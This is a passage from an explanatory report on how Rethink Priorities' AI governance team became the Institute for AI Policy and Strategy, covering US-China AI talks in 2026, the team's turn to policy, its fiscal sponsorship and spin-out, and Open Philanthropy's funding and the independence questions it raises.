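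*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits, which helped later arms control. The two governments ran that project themselves, however, so it is weak evidence about what private experts can achieve.

### Contact between the two countries in 2026

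American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, but the talks then lapsed. In May 2026 the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing to restart them (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

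After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the trip, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

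That exchange is close to what Guest and Williams had suggested for unofficial meetings, but testing models is a common idea and may not have come from them. CHARTS is still a long way off. None of the announced measures restricts a training run or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept chip export controls out of the September proposal. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips were still open after Shenzhen. An agreement that depends on monitoring chips would have to deal with these disputes.

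Neither the American nor the Chinese leadership seems to have had a risk awareness moment in Guest's sense, which requires that extreme measures have become politically possible. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chinese officials have sounded more worried. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations telling the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But speeches are weak evidence that extreme measures have become politically possible.

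IAPS takes part in the unofficial contact that has continued alongside the summits. Two weeks before the Beijing summit, its researcher Karson Elmgren went to China with two Americans from other organisations to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the trip. Elmgren and Guest had also written with Scott Singer about frontier AI risk in China for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Singer convenes track II meetings, and in May he urged the two governments to start talking, arguing that conditions were much better than in 2024 (Singer, 2026).

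The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run the best-established channel, a track II dialogue on AI and national security that has continued for years. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The dialogue has let participants explore new issues before their governments settled on positions. Guest and colleagues had put more weight on building trust between participants, and the Brookings experience suggests that a dialogue can last without much trust between the governments.

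### The turn towards policy in 2023

By June 2023 the team had divided its work into four workstreams, most of which had started only that spring. Grunewald and Aarne worked on compute governance, Guest alone covered China, three people studied AI companies and three studied US regulation. Together they made up nine of the team's 11 staff.

Aird, who co-led the team, explained the change in an overview he said he had written quickly. Public and government concern about AI had grown faster than he and others expected, so major domestic laws now looked achievable. Long strategic studies were also going out of date before anyone could use them, as had happened with the survey. The team would therefore write shorter pieces, finish them faster and aim them at upcoming decisions. It would focus somewhat more on governments and less on companies, and spend more time arguing for particular proposals.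 Aird described most of these shifts as small or moderate, and said the team might reverse them if fewer policy opportunities arose.

The work on companies produced *Deployment Corrections*, which Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams published in autumn 2023. They asked what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, and drew on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A developer might restrict certain users, remove a capability or shut the model down. To keep those options open, they recommended that developers control access to the model, set up a team to plan for emergencies and warn business customers that the service might be withdrawn. The plan cannot work for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. On US regulation, Rethink Priorities announced AIPolicyIdeas.com, a database meant to help policy staff find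 proposals that were feasible and likely to matter. Research on companies soon stopped being a separate workstream; IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists teams for AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China.

### Work that outsiders cannot see

Aird wrote that much of the team's work was nonpublic, though it might share some on request. Guest published only a summary of his study of agreements, partly because he thought a few lines of argument were sensitive. He said the full version reached essentially the same conclusions, so readers probably lose little. The unpublished survey results are a more serious gap, since the survey was done to get them.

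The regulation workstream would be hard to assess even if the team published everything. For the workstream's first few months, the team planned to advise contacts at think tanks, technical organisations and government bodies who were well placed to influence policy directly. If that advice worked, it would appear in proposals under other people's names.

It is therefore hard to judge what Open Philanthropy's money bought. The published papers are only part of the team's work, and there is no way to tell whether the private memos and briefings were better or worse. Open Philanthropy could check whether the survey it commissioned changed its grants, but has not published an account of how it used the results.

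## How and why the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

A few months after turning towards policy in June 2023, the AI governance team began publishing as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Rethink Priorities remained legally responsible for IAPS for at least another two and a half years. During that time, IAPS gained its own executive director and grants, and planned a budget larger than Rethink Priorities'.

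### A new name in autumn 2023

In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, a report for the news site Semafor, Matsakis (2023) dated the first IAPS research to late September 2023. The chip-smuggling forecast and the advice on unofficial diplomacy came out in October.

When IAPS introduced itself, it said its mission was to reduce risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI. It planned to do this by producing research with concrete recommendations and by strengthening "coordination and talent pipelines" in the field. It had staff in San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford.

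Rethink Priorities reposted IAPS's introduction on its own website and said it had "launched" the institute. In a fundraising appeal that November, Rethink Priorities (2023) said it had evolved its AI team into a think tank. The second description is more accurate, since the old department's staff kept working under the new name.

### How the sponsorship worked

As a fiscally sponsored project, IAPS was not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities offers its sponsored projects financial administration, recruitment and operational support, and charges fees that cover the programme's costs. This arrangement lets a new project accept tax-exempt grants and hire people before it has set up a charity.

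Rethink Priorities received the money that donors granted to IAPS. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) reproduces the entry for a $572,000 award to IAPS in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The entry lists IAPS as the grantee and Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. Open Philanthropy's grants to IAPS probably also went to Rethink Priorities, though its grant pages name only IAPS.

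Rethink Priorities presumably also formally employed IAPS's staff. Owain Evans, who directs another sponsored project, Truthful AI, said the arrangement let him hire quickly and keep his own visa. IAPS later planned to set up legal entities in the United States and Britain to make it easier to hire and sponsor work visas in both countries.

IAPS had its own research agendas but not its own board. It stated on its website's *Governance* page that it was accountable to Rethink Priorities' board of directors and that Rethink Priorities' operations department met its operational needs. The board could therefore in principle have overruled IAPS's managers, but neither organisation has described the board choosing research topics.

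IAPS was closer to its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, than most sponsored projects were. Rethink Priorities counted IAPS's work among the 180 research outputs it reported for 2025, but not the work of the other projects it supported administratively. However, it excluded IAPS from its core budget for 2026, so dividing its outputs by its core budget overstates its productivity.

### New leadership and the legal split

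Peter Wildeford co-founded both organisations and at first helped to lead both, as co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities and chief advisory executive of IAPS. By 2025 he had stepped down as co-chief executive. Rethink Priorities announced that Marcus A. Davis would run the group alone, while Wildeford would stay on to work on AI and keep his role at IAPS, which it called an "RP-sponsored think tank".

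In the second half of 2025, IAPS chose Jenny Marron as executive director. According to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*, she had joined in October 2024 as director of policy and engagement, after working at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Wildeford became chief strategy officer. Zoe Williams, one of the researchers who had studied what to do about dangerous models after release, became managing director and took charge of daily operations.

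Marron, a former government official, was a suitable choice to lead IAPS, which wanted to influence government. According to the same announcement, the compute team, now under Amanda El-Dakhakhni, would focus increasingly on "policy engagement". Two years earlier, in mid-2023, Michael Aird had described the turn towards governments as small or moderate.

IAPS had not yet legally separated from Rethink Priorities in November 2025. That month, Rethink Priorities wrote of the "upcoming spin-out" and expected IAPS to become a fully separate entity in 2026. It also listed the spin-out among its challenges for 2025, because preparing for it had put extra demands on the operations staff.

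In *Finance Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from January, IAPS said it planned to leave its sponsor that summer. The new manager would be its first dedicated finance employee and would set up the accounts for the American and British entities, with help from Rethink Priorities' finance team. IAPS expected an annual budget of about $10 million and a staff of about 50 by the end of the year. Rethink Priorities' own core budget for 2026, assuming no growth, was $7.5 million.

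It is unclear whether the split happened on schedule. In early June 2026 the IAPS website still described the institute as a project fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities. The January job advertisement named Rethink Priorities as the sponsor, but IAPS's August advertisement, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, doesn't mention one. The separation may have been complete by then, or someone may only have rewritten the standard text. No known announcement settles the matter.

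The August advertisement shows how far the institute had moved from its origins as a small research team. IAPS had a new 45-seat office in Dupont Circle, in central Washington, and was bringing a group of 30 fellows to the city every six months. It planned to double the size of the fellowship and to start at least two other programmes by the end of the year. Some of the proposed projects, such as workshops on AI strategy for congressional staff, involved no research.

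### The stated reasons

Rethink Priorities has explained the separation twice, each time in answer to a question about a different stage of it. The first question came from a reader of its review of 2023, who was surprised that the group no longer listed any staff under AI governance or existential security. Rethink Priorities replied that the people from both teams were now working under a "new banner" that was better placed to have the impact it wanted to support, but it did not explain why.

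The second question, after the November 2025 update, was about the spin-out. Rethink Priorities answered that both organisations thought they could have more impact apart, for various reasons, including "different operational support needs". The expectation of more impact explains little, since organisations that part voluntarily nearly always think they'll do better that way. The support needs are a more specific reason, though Rethink Priorities did not list them.

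IAPS's hiring plans suggest some of its reasons for becoming independent. It wanted legal entities and visa sponsorship in two countries, a Washington office, and finance staff who could keep up with rapid growth. Rethink Priorities' operations department also had to serve teams working on fish welfare, global health and public opinion. Once IAPS had a budget of $10 million, it could afford to run its own operations and had more to gain from doing so.

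### Other possible motives

A name unconnected with effective altruism may have been useful in Washington. The movement's reputation had suffered after Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and one of its biggest backers, was arrested on fraud charges in 2022. Matsakis reported that Daniel Colson, who ran another AI think tank and had once been active in the movement, had recently tried to distance himself from it.

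Rethink Priorities was thinking about names. In its November 2023 appeal, it asked for $40,000 to $100,000 to test how the public responded to terms such as "effective altruism", "longtermism" and "existential risk", compared with specific dangers such as AI. The phrase "new banner" may also reflect a concern with reputation. But neither organisation has said that IAPS took its name for this reason, and IAPS did not hide the connection. Its website named Rethink Priorities as its sponsor, and Semafor reported the link within a month of the first publications.

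A shortage of money is a less convincing explanation. Rethink Priorities called 2023 "a hard year for fundraising" and warned that much of what it had built was at risk. But the work it described as short of money was mostly in other areas, including animal welfare research, surveys of the effective altruism movement and comparisons between causes. It listed the new AI think tank among its achievements. The large 2022 grant for AI governance was also due to last into 2024.

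A separate institute might still have been easier to fund, because a donor interested only in AI policy could support it without paying for Rethink Priorities' other work, such as its work on shrimp. The gain would have been limited, though, because Rethink Priorities already let donors restrict a gift to one area and offered to raise that area's budget by the same amount, so that the gift would not simply free up money for other areas.

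### A second AI team at Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities announced a new AI Strategy team in the same November 2025 update that mentioned the spin-out, and planned to launch it fully in 2026. One reader asked why it wanted to restart a team it was still spinning out. Rethink Priorities replied that plenty of useful AI work fell outside "DC-centered AI policy", which had become IAPS's main activity. It thought it might be better suited to starting new groups and exploring new research questions about transformative AI.

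The new team would look for gaps in the field, advise funders and governments on strategy, and help other people start projects to fill the gaps. This resembles the AI governance team's work before mid-2023, when it surveyed the field's intermediate goals and organised conferences. The earlier team later decided that long strategic studies went out of date too quickly. AI was developing even faster by 2025, so the problem remained. Rethink Priorities promised research aimed at decisions but did not address this problem in the announcement.

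The new team was tiny. Rethink Priorities estimated that it would spend $25,000 on AI strategy in 2025 and had $15,000 set aside for it at the end of September. It sought $270,000 to set up the team and fund its first year, or $525,000 to run it at full scale. Even the larger sum was less than Open Philanthropy's first contract for AI governance research in 2021.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to IAPS

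Open Philanthropy began making grants to IAPS by name in January 2024. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024) lists the first grant at $3,011,895, for salaries and other operating costs, including researcher development. Open Philanthropy originally published a figure of $2,916,898, then raised it by about $95,000 in July 2024 without giving a reason.

A second grant followed in April 2024, and Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* (2024) describes its purpose in the same words. The two grants totaled $3.84 million, slightly more than the four payments for AI governance between 2021 and 2023 combined. A year later, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025).

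| Award date | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $3,011,895 | Not stated | Salaries and other operating costs |
| April 2024 | $828,049 | Not stated | Salaries and other operating costs |
| April 2025 | $11,510,081 | Two years | General support |
| **Total** | **$15,350,025** | | |

The total is about four times what Open Philanthropy paid for the team's work in 2021–2023. It excludes IAPS's share of a further $2.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities in January 2024 for several programmes. Open Philanthropy did not publish the size of that share.

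The 2022 and 2025 grants each covered two years, so their yearly rates are easy to compare:

2022 grant: $2,728,319 ÷ 2 ≈ $1.4 million a year

2025 grant: $11,510,081 ÷ 2 ≈ $5.8 million a year

The rate of funding rose about 4.2 times, roughly in line with staff numbers. The team had 11 staff in mid-2023, and IAPS expected about 50 by the end of 2026. Most of the increase therefore seems to have paid for a larger institute rather than more funding per researcher.

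The grant terms also became less restrictive. The 2022 grant was for expanding Rethink Priorities' research on AI governance, while the 2025 grant supports the institute as a whole. Marron and her colleagues can spend it on a fellowship, an office or a research topic that Open Philanthropy never considered. This freedom lasts only as long as the grant, and IAPS has to keep Open Philanthropy's confidence to get another.

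### One donor behind several think tanks

Semafor published its report in October 2023, when Congress was strongly interested in AI after the release of ChatGPT. Matsakis wrote that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in Washington within a few months, most linked to effective altruism, and that Dustin Moskovitz was among their funders. She traced IAPS's money through Rethink Priorities to the 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy. Another Open Philanthropy grantee, the Center for AI Safety, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

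By her figures, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, and the 2022 grant was less than 1% of that. IAPS on its own was therefore a minor concern, and the worry was about what Open Philanthropy's grantees could do together.

Matsakis also reported, citing an unnamed person, that IAPS had been coordinating with CNAS. Neither organisation answered her request for comment. The joint work soon became public when CNAS published the papers on smuggling and secure chips under their authors' names. Think tanks often collaborate, and this was not improper. But a congressional aide who received similar advice on chips from IAPS and CNAS might have counted it as two independent opinions, even though the same researchers had worked on both and Open Philanthropy funded both organisations.

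The article's examples show that one donor did not control the whole field. Eric Gastfriend told Semafor that he alone was funding his new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Both men had helped to organise effective altruism student groups, so a shared outlook was not limited to groups that Moskovitz funded.

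That outlook concerned Matsakis most. She argued that these groups belonged to one ideological tradition, whose followers worry mainly about AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on Earth. She thought there were good arguments against making this the main focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside the "bubble".

A donor can have this kind of influence without telling a researcher what to write. Open Philanthropy looked for people who shared its worry about transformative AI. If it funds many such groups, and people with other concerns have less money, legislators will hear more about catastrophic risk even if every report is honest. Supporters of the funding could reply that AI companies have far more money for influencing governments, and that before 2023 hardly anyone in Washington was paid to think about these risks. That is a reasonable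 defence of the funding, but it doesn't make the funded groups independent of one another.

### IAPS's independence policy

IAPS did not reply to Semafor, so its published policy on funding is the closest thing to an answer. When it introduced itself, IAPS called intellectual independence a core value and said it was nonpartisan and took no money from for-profit organisations. It linked to a separate policy for the details.

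In the version on its governance page, which was still online in April 2026, IAPS also refuses any funding that it believes "might compromise our intellectual independence" and states that all its money comes from philanthropic organisations and individual donors. The launch text was only a summary, so these extra commitments may have been in the policy from the beginning.

The ban on corporate money deals with a conflict of interest. IAPS advises governments on export controls and on rules for AI companies, and a chip maker or AI developer might profit from its conclusions. A philanthropist who owned shares in such a company could still give if IAPS saw no threat to its independence. IAPS makes that judgement itself, and the policy includes no test for it.

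Semafor's concern was about a philanthropic funder, and this policy expressly allows philanthropic funding. It sets no limit on the share of the budget that can come from one donor. It also does not cover whether a funder may see drafts, or what IAPS would do if its research led it to oppose a policy its main funder favoured.

Rethink Priorities had been more open about the problem. In its 2023 appeal to small donors, it described the campaign as a fight to survive as an "intellectually independent" organisation, and admitted that it sometimes disagreed with its funders about which work was most valuable. It also warned that without more money of its own it would have to do more private work for clients. By that reasoning, an organisation's independence depends partly on having enough different donors, regardless of its rules.

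IAPS has not published a breakdown of its income, so its reliance on Open Philanthropy can only be estimated roughly from known grants. At $5.8 million a year, the 2025 grant would cover about 58% of IAPS's expected $10 million budget. The award from Tallinn's fund would cover another 6% if IAPS spent it all in one year. The remaining $3.7 million or so could come from other donors, reserves or further Open Philanthropy grants, which would increase that reliance. If the 2025 grant's two years began when Open Philanthropy awarded it, the grant will run out in about April 2027, less than a year after the planned spin-out.
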